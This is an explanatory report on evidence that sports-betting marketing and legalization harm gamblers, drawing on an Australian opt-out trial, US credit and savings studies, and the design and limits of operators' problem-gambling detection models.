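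A sportsbook could separate the explanations by hiding microbets from a random half of its new customers and giving both groups the PGSI a year later. Researchers would need about 2,900 completed questionnaires from each group to detect a fall in problem gambling from 9% to 7%.

Whether removing microbets would prevent harm depends heavily on whether microbets cause gambling problems or people with gambling problems are drawn to microbets. The direction of cause matters less when deciding who should receive suggestions to place them. If people with gambling problems place microbets more often, a recommender that learns from past bets will suggest microbets to them more often, even if microbets did not cause their problems.

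## What trials, account records and legalization studies show about harm

Customers who receive many offers may gamble more because of them, or may receive them because they already gamble heavily. An experiment can separate these explanations, unlike a comparison of customers who get many messages with those who get few. A group led by Central Queensland University in Australia has run such an experiment.

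### A trial of opting out

For *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), Rockloff, Browne and colleagues recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving direct marketing from every betting company they had an account with. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% to opt out and the rest to carry on as usual, balancing the groups by age, gender and PGSI score. Every 48 hours for two weeks in August 2023, participants reported how many bets they placed, how much they staked, and whether betting had caused any of ten short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about it.

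The final sample was 227 people, of whom 96 had opted out. Their average age was 45, 62% were men, and 52% were in the moderate-risk or problem range of the PGSI. The people who opted out bet less and reported less harm:

| Per 48 hours | Marketing as usual | Opted out | Difference in averages | Difference for a typical bettor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 1.78 | 1.37 | −23% | −36% (−56% to −11%) |
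| Money staked | A$26.50 | A$16.20 | −39% | −53% (−71% to −26%) |
| Harms reported | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% | −51% (−77% to −18%) |

The last column converts the reported results back to ordinary units. A few people bet far more than the rest, so the researchers compressed large values before fitting their statistical model and reported the results on that scale. A stake of x dollars becomes ((x + 1)^−0.1 − 1)/−0.1. The control group's level on this scale was 2.02, or about A$8.50. Opting out lowered it by 0.53 (interval 0.21 to 0.84), to 1.49, or about A$4. Bets and harms convert in the same way. The conversions are rough because they treat the control group's level as exact, but they show how uncertain the size of the effect is.

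The 39% refers to money staked, not money lost. Over the two weeks, average stakes were A$185.50 in the control group and A$113.40 in the opt-out group. At a 4.5% hold, that A$72 difference amounts to only about A$3 in expected losses, so a two-thirds drop in reported harm looks surprisingly large. A few people may have lost much more than the average. People who had just opted out may also have felt better about their betting regardless of what they lost.

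Betting companies commonly defend direct marketing as ordinary competition for customers, according to Rockloff and colleagues, but the trial's results are evidence against this defense. If the messages only moved bets from one company to another, people who opted out of all of them would bet as much as before. The trial measured participants' total sports and race betting, and the figures were lower in the opt-out group.

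### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial's main weakness is that the researchers excluded most of the people they had assigned to opt out. They enrolled 400 people and assigned at least 247 to that group, but excluded 151 of them for not sending proof, such as a screenshot, that they had opted out. About 39% of the opt-out group remained, compared with at least 86% of the control group.

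Participants had to send a separate proof for each betting account they held, except in the control group, which didn't have to send any. The people who finished may have been better organized, had fewer accounts or cared less about bonuses, and they might have bet less that fortnight anyway. The two groups were similar in age, gender and PGSI score at the start, but the published comparison doesn't cover how many accounts they had or how much they had been staking.

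The usual remedy is to compare all participants in the groups they were originally assigned to. If opting out reduced bets by 23% among the 39% who proved they had opted out, and had no effect on the others, the whole assigned group would have placed about 9% fewer bets. A trial this small could easily miss a difference of that size.

The researchers hadn't registered an analysis plan in advance, and they call the results exploratory. Participants knew that they had opted out, so some may have treated the two weeks as a break from betting. The surveys didn't ask about casino games or slot machines, which some people may have used instead. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, but the gaps in stakes and harm didn't clearly narrow.

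Some marketing, including messages from affiliates, probably still reached the people who had opted out, which would make the measured effect too small. Affiliates are the websites, tipsters and influencers that betting companies pay to bring in customers. An affiliate typically earns 25% to 40% of everything a recruited customer ever loses, according to Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) in *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*, the government-funded study that included the trial.

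Hing and colleagues conclude that a ban on direct marketing would reduce harm across Australia. The trial makes this plausible, but it included only people willing to opt out, and a ban would also affect people who like the offers and might look for them elsewhere. Australia already prohibits sign-up offers, but *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review of marketing restrictions, describes a study of 20 young adults in which almost half had used them anyway, probably through offshore companies.

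Philip Newall, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* that he sees no reason why advertising on television or social media would not have similar effects, but the trial did not test this. Notifications go to account holders who can bet within seconds, while television advertisements also reach people who have never gambled.

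Roughly half the sample was in the moderate-risk or problem range, so the trial is relevant to people with gambling problems. But the published results don't separate PGSI groups either, so they can't show whether these people respond to marketing more strongly than others.

### Messages and betting from day to day

Several studies divide people by gambling risk, but they are observational. Hing and colleagues surveyed 1,015 regular bettors and then followed them with the same kind of 48-hour survey. Across 4,020 responses, each additional message from a betting company was associated with more bets, more money staked and more harm.

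The timing of the messages makes these results hard to interpret. Companies told the researchers that they send more messages before weekends and big events, when people bet more anyway. In the trial, betting peaked at weekends in both groups. An analysis that doesn't fully adjust for the sporting calendar will therefore attribute to the messages some bets that people would have placed without them.

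People in the moderate-risk or problem group reported receiving more messages than other bettors, and said more often that the messages had influenced their betting. The companies said they tailor messages and inducements to customer profiles, which could explain the extra messages. But people with several betting accounts also received more messages, and having more accounts would bring more marketing even without personalization.

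Participants also forwarded 678 messages to the researchers. About half promoted an inducement, such as a bonus bet. Participants' estimates of how many messages had directly led them to bet ranged from "a few" to "about half". These answers help describe what people notice, but someone who opens a betting app after a notification may have been about to open it anyway.

Smaller daily surveys found similar links. A week-long 2018 study by Russell and colleagues, summarized in *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, followed 98 sports bettors and 104 race bettors. The sports bettors received an average of 3.7 emails and 2.3 texts, and the race bettors received 6.5 emails and 4.3 texts. Emails were associated mainly with intentions to bet, and texts with spending. Texts may be more persuasive than emails, or companies may save them for customers they expect to bet soon.

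*What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a 2025 review, describes two other studies that bear more directly on harm. Browne and colleagues (2019) asked bettors how much they intended to spend and later how much they had spent. Bettors who saw more advertising and inducements were more likely to bet and staked more, but only the race bettors also spent more than they had planned. Spending more than planned is closer to harm than betting more, but it is hard to measure, and Rockloff and colleagues found a similar measure too unreliable to use in their trial.

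Wardle and colleagues (2022) surveyed a large, representative sample of British sports bettors. Those at higher risk of gambling harm were much more likely to say that marketing prompted them to spend money they hadn't planned to, and the difference was largest for problem gamblers. The survey couldn't measure how much unplanned money they spent, but this result, the Australian survey and the matched-deposit finding by Farrell and colleagues all suggest that people with gambling problems are more responsive to offers. A promotion-response model trained on their past behavior would probably detect this responsiveness, even if the company didn't measure gambling problems.

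### Before and after legal online betting

Legalization in the United States provides a much larger source of evidence. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. States then legalized it at different times, so economists can compare changes in states that had legalized it with changes over the same period in those that had not.

Suppose the share of adults who are seriously behind on a debt rises from 10% before a state legalizes online betting to 11% three years later. Over the same period, the share rises from 9% to 9.7% in a state that didn't legalize it. With this method, the estimated effect of legalization is the first state's rise of one percentage point minus the second's rise of 0.7, or 0.3 points. This assumes that both states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

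The approach avoids comparing bettors with non-bettors, who differ in many ways. In a national survey from early 2025, online sports gamblers were typically younger and had higher incomes than non-gamblers (Fulford 2026, *Online sports gambling and financial wellbeing in the United States*). Some could therefore look better off than people who never bet, even if betting had cost them money.

*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combines consumer spending data with credit reports. After mobile betting became legal, spending at sportsbooks rose about tenfold, and the share of people who deposited money with one in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points. The credit estimates leave out the first year after legalization because debts take time to build up. After that year, the share of people at least 90 days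 late on a debt was 0.31 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been (95% interval about 0.09 to 0.53), from a base of 10.7%.

The increase was larger for younger people. Among cardholders under 40, the share seriously behind on credit card payments rose by 1.02 points, while people over 65, who are much less likely to bet, showed no clear change on any type of debt. If the whole 0.31-point rise came from the 3.1% of people who had started betting, about one new bettor in ten fell seriously behind because of legalization. Goss and Mangrum warn this calculation is rough because it assumes legalization affected nobody else's finances.

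The results for places just outside the legal states are harder to explain. People there can drive across the border and bet on their phones. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the share of people betting rose by only 0.44 percentage points, about a seventh of the rise in legal states. Yet credit card delinquency among people under 40 rose by 1.25 points, slightly more than in the legal states. Even if young adults took up betting at twice the average rate, their delinquency rate would have risen by more than the share of them betting in a given quarter.

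Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states fund helplines and support that the border counties may lack. Lacking this support might make each bettor's problems worse, but it is unlikely to account for so many more people in trouble. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way. A regional economic trend could also explain some of it, and could have inflated the estimates for the legal states too.

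### Why the credit studies disagree

Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2026), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, find far larger effects using credit reports for about 7 million Americans. Legalizing any kind of sports betting lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, and adding online betting where in-person betting was already legal lowered them by about 12 points. They also find more bankruptcies, more debt in collections, and more late payments on credit cards and car loans.

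The 12-point figure is difficult to reconcile with how few people bet. If 3.1% of people had taken up betting and nobody else's score had changed, new bettors would have had to lose almost 390 points on average, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 850. The highest survey estimate Goss and Mangrum cite is that 15% of adults bet online in a year. Even at 15%, bettors would have to lose an average of 80 points, including those who placed only a few small bets.

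Goss and Mangrum find that the median score fell by about one point. Their ZIP-code estimate is statistically significant, but their county estimate isn't. A median can miss damage among people whose scores were already low, which is a reason to expect it to fall less than the average, but a 12-point drop in the average is still hard to explain.

Part of the explanation may be that the 12-point estimate uses states that had in-person betting but had not yet added online betting as its comparison group. By June 2023, only eight states had in-person betting alone, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens’ Personal Financial Health Suffered*. With so few states, an unrelated improvement in credit in two or three of them could make online betting look much more damaging than it is.

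The estimates also changed substantially between drafts. A version from April 2025 put the effect of online betting on credit scores at 2.75 points and the rise in bankruptcies at about 10%, according to *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook. An earlier version put the rise in bankruptcies at 25% to 30%. A revised version again put it at about 25%, according to Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, an article from the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family. None of these drafts found that online betting improved people's finances, but the size of the harm depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

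Goss and Mangrum find no increase in bankruptcy, but their estimate is too imprecise to confirm or rule out the increase that Hollenbeck and colleagues report. Goss and Mangrum measure the share of people with a bankruptcy on their credit report, and their 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 0.1. Daily Citizen quotes the revised paper by Hollenbeck and colleagues as estimating roughly 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year nationwide. Among some 260 million adults, that is about 0.01 percentage points a year, or 0.03 over three years, which is well inside Goss and Mangrum's interval.

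### Savings, food and calls for help

In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2026) use households' transaction records and find that betting reduced savings and investment without displacing other spending or other gambling. The effects were largest among frequent bettors and households with low savings. According to BYU's *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*, households saved roughly 20 cents less for each dollar they put into a betting app, and the heaviest bettors cut their investment deposits by more than half.

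This estimate also changed between versions of the study. According to Goss and Mangrum, the 2024 version found that an extra dollar of betting reduced deposits into brokerage accounts by nearly a dollar. The later figure is the better one to cite, and it is still a sizable effect for households with little savings.

It is less settled whether betting replaces other gambling. In a separate study, summarized on the economist Poet Larsen's *Published Papers* page, state lottery sales fell by 5.4% to 6.2% in the 16 months after online sports betting began. Household transaction records can miss lottery spending because many people buy tickets with cash. If betting partly replaces lottery play, bettors would have lost some of the money anyway, so not all of their betting losses should be counted as new harm.

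*Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) finds that fewer households had enough to eat after their state legalized sports betting. It estimates an additional 284,000 households without enough food across nine states. The effect lasted for three to five months during each NFL season. This timing makes the result more convincing, because a gradual rise in rents or prices wouldn't follow the football calendar. Seasonal costs, such as winter heating, could still affect the estimate if they changed differently in the states that legalized betting.

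The textbook chapter also describes a study of calls to the national problem gambling helpline, in which Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal (2026) found that calls rose by about 22.8% with online legalization and hardly changed with in-person legalization. They also report an association between online legalization and suicides, mainly among young, unmarried and less educated men, though a state-level association can't show that gambling caused any particular death.

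Helpline calls can rise without an increase in problem gambling, because betting advertisements often carry the helpline number. The chapter counters that in-person sportsbooks also advertise, and calls did not rise with them. That comparison rules out advertising as the cause only if in-person and online sportsbooks advertise about equally. Online sportsbooks can sign up anyone with a phone, so they have reason to advertise much more widely than a casino does.

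Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025) reports even larger changes in a study of more than 700,000 gamblers in 11 states. Legalization raised their gambling spending by 369% and rates of "irresponsible gambling" by 372%. The 2026 version of this research, *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur), notes that its estimates cover only activity in regulated digital channels. Someone who moved from an illegal bookmaker to a legal app would therefore look like a new gambler. Such spending data can't test the gambling industry's claim that legalization draws people away from the illegal market. Credit reports and measures of hunger are better tests because they also reflect losses to illegal bookmakers.

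Some economists defend legalization or doubt the research on it. Kurt Rotthoff of Seton Hall University argues in a working paper that legal sports betting brings significant benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Should Regulators Address Sports Betting Advertisements?* (2025). Walker and Evans (2026), whom the textbook chapter cites, argue that much of the research on sports betting is weak and leads to bad regulation. The disagreement over credit scores partly supports that criticism. But studies of debt, savings and food, which use different data, all find harm after legalization, and even Goss and Mangrum's smaller estimates would mean serious trouble for a substantial share of new bettors.

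### Harm from betting and harm from personalization

The studies described here provide fairly good evidence that legal online betting harms some people financially, and weaker but direct evidence that marketing messages add to harm. None of them compares personalized offers with untargeted ones, so it is unknown how much of the harm comes from using customers' data to choose the messages.

Goss and Mangrum compare places with and without legal mobile betting, so their estimates combine the effects of easier access, advertising, fast bets, promotions and personalization. Comparing online with in-person betting isolates personalization only slightly better, because phones also let people bet at any hour, without a trip to a sportsbook, using money straight from a bank account. Online betting could therefore be more harmful than in-person betting even if every customer received identical offers.

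The daily surveys come closer to testing personalization because they examine messages, some of which companies tailor. Tailoring could add to harm by making a message more persuasive to its recipient, or by sending more messages to people whose gambling is already risky. But the surveys can't separate these effects from each other or from the effect of receiving more messages of any kind.

The Australian trial doesn't show how much of the A$72 difference in average stakes came from personalization, because the opt-out group received much less of both general and tailored marketing than the control group. Separating the two effects would require a third group that received as many offers as the control group, with the same total value, but chosen without any customer data. The trial's results are compatible with this group staking an average of A$180, close to the control group's A$185.50,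 or only A$120. Personalization would explain about A$5 of the difference in the first case and about A$65 in the second.

The trial also suggests that betting would cause some harm without personal offers. The opt-out group still staked A$113.40 on average and reported about a third as many harms as the control group. Some marketing still reached the opt-out group, but it seems unlikely to have caused all the remaining harm.

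Personalization could also reduce harm for some customers and increase it for others without changing the total amount of marketing. If an uplift model moved bonuses from the heaviest losers to people struggling to stop, the change would not show up in a study that only counted messages.

A betting company could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning customers to two groups, one whose offers its model chooses and one that gets the same offers, in the same numbers, at random. Customers would answer the PGSI before the trial, and researchers would then track their stakes, losses and reported harms. If stakes varied as much as in the Australian trial, a trial with about 2,600 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect a quarter as large as the effect of opting out. That is a small number for a company with millions of customers. However, sending bonuses to people with known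 gambling problems would be hard to justify. Researchers could exclude the highest scorers and compare the remaining groups, or give the high scorers no offers and record how often the model would have chosen them.

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures (2026) has put about $2.6 million into 12 new studies of American sports betting. One, led by members of Baker's team and due to run until 2028, will examine how wins, losses and promotional incentives change the same person's betting over time. Another will estimate how advertising affects app downloads and betting. The published descriptions don't mention a comparison between personalized and untargeted offers.

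## Models that try to detect problem gambling

Betting companies use customers' account records to choose offers, and the same records can help them find customers who are being harmed by their gambling. Many online operators run a risk-detection model for this purpose, some because the law requires it.

### How a risk-detection model is built

Developers first turn raw records into features, which are numbers that summarize a customer's behavior over some period. Some are simple, such as deposits per day, average stake and session length. *Can behavioural insights be used to reduce risky play in online environments?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2018) used a more complex one, the standard deviation of the logarithms of a customer's stakes, to measure how erratic the stakes were. A customer who always stakes the same amount scores 0, and one who stakes £5, £30, £140 and £2 in a day scores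 1.89. Customers who scored above 1.5 tended to have somewhat higher scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), and those above 2.5 much higher ones.

Loss chasing is harder to measure because an account doesn't record why someone placed a bet. *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers* (Edson, Louderback and colleagues, 2025) used bet size, odds and the time between bets as signs of chasing. Developers also have to decide how far back to count losses, since a large bet could be a response to losing the previous bet, to the previous day's losses or to a bad month. *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods* (Edson, Tom and LaPlante, 2026) compared five periods for adding up losses, using the records of 36,325 sports bettors.

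The model then needs a label, the outcome it learns to predict, which is usually whether the customer self-excluded or had a high PGSI score. Developers train the model on some customers whose label they know and test it on others. The trained model gives each customer a risk score, and the company flags everyone above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more people with gambling problems but also flags more people without them.

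Finally, the company decides how to respond when a model flags a customer. It might send an email, phone the customer, pause bonuses, impose a limit or close the account. Norsk Rikstoto, Norway's horse-betting monopoly, uses a model called Mentor that sorts customers into four risk groups every day, according to *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*. Mentor bases the groups on trends in measures such as days played, number of bets, losses and loss limits.

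Detecting problem gambling may not require a complicated model. The Behavioural Insights Team trained one on data from about 10,500 online gamblers, and features based on stakes accounted for 58% of its predictive power. When the researchers stopped the model from combining features, its predictive power fell by less than 1%. Jake Shannin, who worked on the harm model that DraftKings shelved, believes even simple rules do better than guessing, and these results support his view.

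### Self-exclusion or survey answers

Self-exclusion is a convenient label because companies already record when customers self-exclude. But it is rare. The Behavioural Insights Team examined 1,648 accounts at one operator, and only 6 had self-excluded in two years, far too few to train a model. The training data would also label customers as healthy if they had a gambling problem but had not self-excluded.

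Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025), in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial models. They note that only a small minority of people with gambling problems self-exclude, and that some people self-exclude for other reasons. A model trained on self-exclusion may also be best at finding people who are already trying to stop. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, the signs of a future self-exclusion included frequent use of limits, earlier self-exclusions, repeated deposits in one session and the use of several payment methods. Someone who never uses limits or self-exclusion would not show the first two signs.

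PGSI answers are closer to what the company wants to know, because they cover harm that doesn't appear in an account. But only some customers answer surveys, and some of those play down their problems. The answers also reflect gambling with every company. A customer who places a few small bets with this company may score 15 because of heavy losses on a competitor's app, and no model could detect that from this company's records.

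The cut-off causes errors too. If the label requires a score of 8 or more, a customer who scores 7 gets the same label as one who scores 0. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a 2026 review, describes the labels in this research as proxies rather than clinical diagnoses.

PGSI answers are a better label than self-exclusion for training a model to find people who are being harmed now. Self-exclusion is still useful for checking a model, because researchers can test whether the model flagged the person before the date they self-excluded.

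### A test on two Australian betting sites

In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a betting company can predict problem gambling from its own records, and how much a few survey questions add. They surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and matched the answers to the operators' account data. The survey included the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) and asked about income, employment, satisfaction with gambling and number of betting accounts.

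The researchers trained five types of model to identify customers who scored 8 or more on the PGSI. The best was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen high-risk customer a higher score than a randomly chosen lower-risk one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

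| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 30 days of account data | 0.752 |
| Account data and number of betting accounts | 0.758 |
| Account data and satisfaction with gambling | 0.837 |
| Account data and both answers | 0.850 |

Six months of account data worked about as well as 30 days. The most useful account features were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. In a separate study of 1,611 online gamblers, *Using machine-learning algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (2026), the best predictors similarly included deposits per session, money bet per day and session length.

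Heirene and colleagues conclude that companies could use such models soon after a customer registers. That goes somewhat beyond their test, which used the 30 days before the survey, not the first 30 days of an account. The researchers had six months of data for 1,349 of the 1,470 customers. New customers may behave differently while they try out the app and use up sign-up offers.

The large gain from the satisfaction question also calls for caution, because participants answered it in the same survey as the PGSI. Someone who felt bad about their gambling would probably say so in both places. A single question that captured much of what the PGSI's nine questions measure would still be valuable, but people may answer differently when the betting company is asking and their account is at stake. The Behavioural Insights Team warned that some gamblers would understate their problems if they knew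 a high score would get them barred.

The models correctly identified 65–76% of the high-risk customers and 71–84% of the others. Between 33% and 50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk. These figures imply that roughly 16–20% of the participants were high-risk, about twice Tran and colleagues' worldwide estimate for sports bettors. On a site with a lower proportion of problem gamblers, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

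A grant funded by the casino company Bally's paid for part of the research. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published their code, but not the customer data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and 2% of them have a gambling problem. Its model flags 70% of these people and 10% of everyone else. Of the 2,000 customers with a problem, the model flags 1,400 and misses 600. It also flags 9,800 of the 98,000 customers without one. Only 1,400 of the 11,200 flagged customers, or 12.5%, have a gambling problem.

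The model nevertheless classifies 89.6% of customers correctly, though a model that flagged nobody would reach 98%. Ghaharian and colleagues criticize the industry's accuracy claims on the same grounds. They found one vendor advertising more than 80% accuracy, another 87%, and the betting company Entain over 90%. Nobody can tell which of these models is best, or whether any is good, without knowing how common problems were among the customers tested and how the company defined risk.

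The 2% figure is an assumption, and it may be too low for a betting app. The table shows results for the same model at the rates of problem gambling that Tran and colleagues estimate for sports bettors and for players of online casino games and slots. In the last column, the share of customers without gambling problems who are wrongly flagged is set at 22% instead of 10%, because 22% is near the middle of the range that Heirene and colleagues found.

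| Customers with a problem | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Share right if 22% of others are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,400 | 9,800 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 8.9% (sports bettors) | 6,230 | 9,110 | 41% | 24% |
| 15.8% (casino and slots) | 11,060 | 8,420 | 57% | 37% |

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it stays the same no matter how rare gambling problems are. Marionneau and colleagues therefore recommend a measure based on precision (the share of flagged people who have gambling problems) and recall (the share of people with gambling problems whom the model flags). Only three of the studies they reviewed used it.

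### Pausing bonuses and closing accounts

In the 2% example, the company flags seven customers wrongly for every one it flags correctly. Taking the same action on all of them is worthwhile only if it helps a person with a gambling problem more than seven times as much as it hurts a person without one.

Pausing bonuses could easily pass that test. A wrongly flagged customer misses only a free bet, while someone with a gambling problem gets fewer prompts to bet, which seemed to reduce betting and harm in the Australian opt-out trial. Closing accounts is much harder to justify, because 9,800 people would lose a pastime they enjoy and many would resent being treated as addicts. It may not help the other 1,400 much if they can open an account with a competitor.

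A company can therefore set a low threshold for pausing bonuses, a higher one for a phone call, and close accounts only after a person reviews the case. If staff reviewed all 11,200 flags and upheld 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones, 1,260 correct flags and 1,960 false ones would remain, so 39% would be correct. Heirene and colleagues likewise recommend using a model's output to guide proportionate support, not to label customers definitively as problem gamblers.

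Companies may be setting their thresholds far too high. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of two groups of online sports bettors in which fewer than 1% exceeded any risk threshold. If 8.9% of customers have a problem, a system that flags 1% of customers will miss about eight in nine of those with a problem, even if every flag is right.

### Early warning and a shared benchmark

Marionneau and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't work pre-emptively. In most of the studies they reviewed, the account data and the label covered the same period, so the models learned to recognize harm that had already happened. Thirteen studies made forecasts, but usually only for the following day. Researchers also typically combined detailed records into totals covering one to twelve months, so a customer who loses their savings over one weekend might not stand out until the month's total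 is calculated.

In *Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling*, Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues (2025) studied how stable an online casino model's predictions are over time. They argue that such a model could work in real time, which would let a company act sooner. Detecting a problem on the day it appears is different from predicting it months ahead, but it is still worthwhile because gambling problems can last for years.

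The abilities of companies' own models are hard to judge. Marionneau and colleagues could not systematically assess the 11 commercial models because the public descriptions left out the data and methods, and many amounted to promotional material.

Ghaharian and colleagues propose a shared benchmark, a set of standard datasets that would let anyone test a model on the same task with the same measure of success. The datasets would vary in how long a period they cover, how much the customers gamble and which products they use. One of their four examples would test early warning by having a model predict, from only a customer's first seven days of data, whether that customer will be at risk six months later.

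Another example covers only highly engaged customers, which would expose a weakness that an ordinary test can hide. A model may score well just by separating people who bet often from people who rarely bet, without being able to tell which frequent bettors are in trouble.

To protect trade secrets, companies could submit their predictions for scoring against hidden labels. This would not show how a company produced the predictions, so the proposal also describes a stricter option in which companies give the organizers a working copy of the model to run.

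The main obstacle to a benchmark is getting the data. The closest thing so far is a set of records from the European betting site bwin, with some accounts labeled by the reason the customer closed them. These records are old and cover only one operator. Another possible source is Massachusetts, where the law requires casinos to supply anonymized customer records that qualified researchers can use. The organizers would also have to agree on a definition of harm and decide who runs the benchmark.

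A benchmark could help settle whether a model built for one company works at another. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, models transferred reasonably well across countries and operators. Ghaharian and colleagues, however, cite studies in which customer risk profiles and models transferred poorly between brands and over time. Even an excellent benchmark result wouldn't show that customers gamble less after the company flags them.

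### Trials of messages, limits and calls

The Behavioural Insights Team ran two randomized trials on customers whom betting companies had already flagged. The first was at Sky Betting and Gaming, the company in the RTM case, which used a model to predict who was likely to self-exclude. Flagged customers received three emails over 30 days describing protective tools such as deposit limits. The researchers randomly sent 12,711 customers either the usual first email or one of three new versions. Two of the new versions took customers closer to the tools and raised the share who used one within five days from about 6.9% to 8.5%.

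In the second trial, on 7,564 customers of bet365, a pop-up linking directly to a tool raised the tool's use from about 6.7% to 12%. Telling customers that they gambled more than others made no difference in either trial. Neither company's customers changed how much they deposited or lost, or how long they played, though the researchers cautioned that the trials were not designed to test this and may have been too small to detect a change.

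Prompting players to set deposit limits had similarly disappointing results. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) studied 4,328 new slots players at a Finnish gambling company, which prompted some of them to set a limit when they registered, just before their first deposit or just after it. Of those prompted at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who got no prompt. Yet prompted players lost about as much over 90 days as unprompted players, including among the 10% who played most often.

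The limits were easy to get around because players chose their own amount and could raise or remove it with seven days' notice. Most also gambled on only a few days, so a limit may never have affected them. Setting a limit without a prompt was still a useful warning sign. Players who did so lost more than those who never set one, which suggests that some were already worried about their gambling.

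Messages can also fail to change what most customers do. In a trial by Heirene and Gainsbury, described in the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, messages raised the share of customers who set a limit from 0.08% to 0.71%. This is a nearly ninefold increase, but more than 99% of the customers who got a message still set no limit.

Some evidence suggests that customers gamble less when they are shown personalized feedback on their own gambling behavior. *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared 1,015 people who used a feedback tool with 15,216 similar customers who did not, and found that the tool's users spent significantly less time and money gambling. But the study did not randomly assign people to use the tool, so those who did may already have wanted to cut down. Auer also worked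 for a company that sells such tools.

Phone calls have the strongest results. In *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) worked with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. They sorted customers from the top 0.5% by spending into 1,003 groups of three similar people, then randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. The callers told customers about their losses and encouraged them to reflect on their gambling.

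The researchers measured theoretical loss (the amount staked multiplied by the house's advantage), which removes luck from the comparison. The 12-week figures come from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* and the 12-month figures from *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, a follow-up study.

| Change in theoretical loss | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
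| After 12 weeks | −29% | −15% | −3% |
| Over 12 months | −30% | −13% | −7% |

The 12-month results appear to cover only the 596 of 1,003 groups where the contact went as planned. People who answer such a call may be more willing to change than those who don't. If the 23-point gap between the call and no contact applied only to those 596 groups, and the calls had no effect in the rest, the average effect would be about 14 points, which would still be large for one phone call.

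The trial also tracked gambling only at Norsk Tipping. More than 90% of the customers contacted stayed with the company, according to ScienceNordic's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*, but some may have moved part of their betting elsewhere. That is a bigger risk in an American state with several competing sportsbooks.

Norsk Tipping chose these customers without machine learning, by picking the biggest spenders. It has since called customers for several reasons, including their risk rating from a player-tracking system. Gambling fell by small to medium amounts in the 12 weeks after calls Norsk Tipping made between 2022 and 2024, according to Landauer, who reviewed the study for the research digest The BASIS. The decline was among the smallest for customers who had long been rated high-risk and larger for those who had only recently received that rating,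 which is a reason to call early.

This study had no control group, and only 57% of the 4,752 customers completed a call. Customers phoned during an unusually bad month will often lose less afterwards even if the call does nothing. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared customers in Sweden whom the company reached by phone with those it tried and failed to reach. Of the customers it reached, 10% set limits and 11% self-excluded, compared with 5% and 8% of the others. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, because who answers the phone is not random.

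A better test began at Norsk Rikstoto in February 2026. In *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*, University of Bergen researchers are randomly assigning customers whom the company's algorithm rates as high risk to get a phone call or no call. With 195 participants, the trial can detect only fairly large effects.

### When one company runs both models

The calls worked by reducing the company's income from its most profitable customers. The Norwegian participants had been losing an average of about €170 a week. If a call lowered their actual losses by 23 percentage points more than no contact did, the company would give up about €2,000 a year per customer. A state-owned company can accept that, but a private sportsbook would have to explain it to shareholders, and the customer might start betting with a competitor.

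Jonsson writes that gambling companies usually treat the customers who have lost the most as VIPs, whereas Norsk Tipping phones them about their losses. Jonsson is a specialist at Sustainable Interaction, the vendor that advertises more than 80% accuracy, and so has a commercial interest in this field.

The same conflict affects where a company sets its threshold for flagging customers. The company keeps the revenue from anyone with a gambling problem whom the model misses, and may lose revenue from anyone the model flags wrongly. Both errors therefore give it a reason to flag fewer people, unless a regulator or a court makes missed cases expensive.

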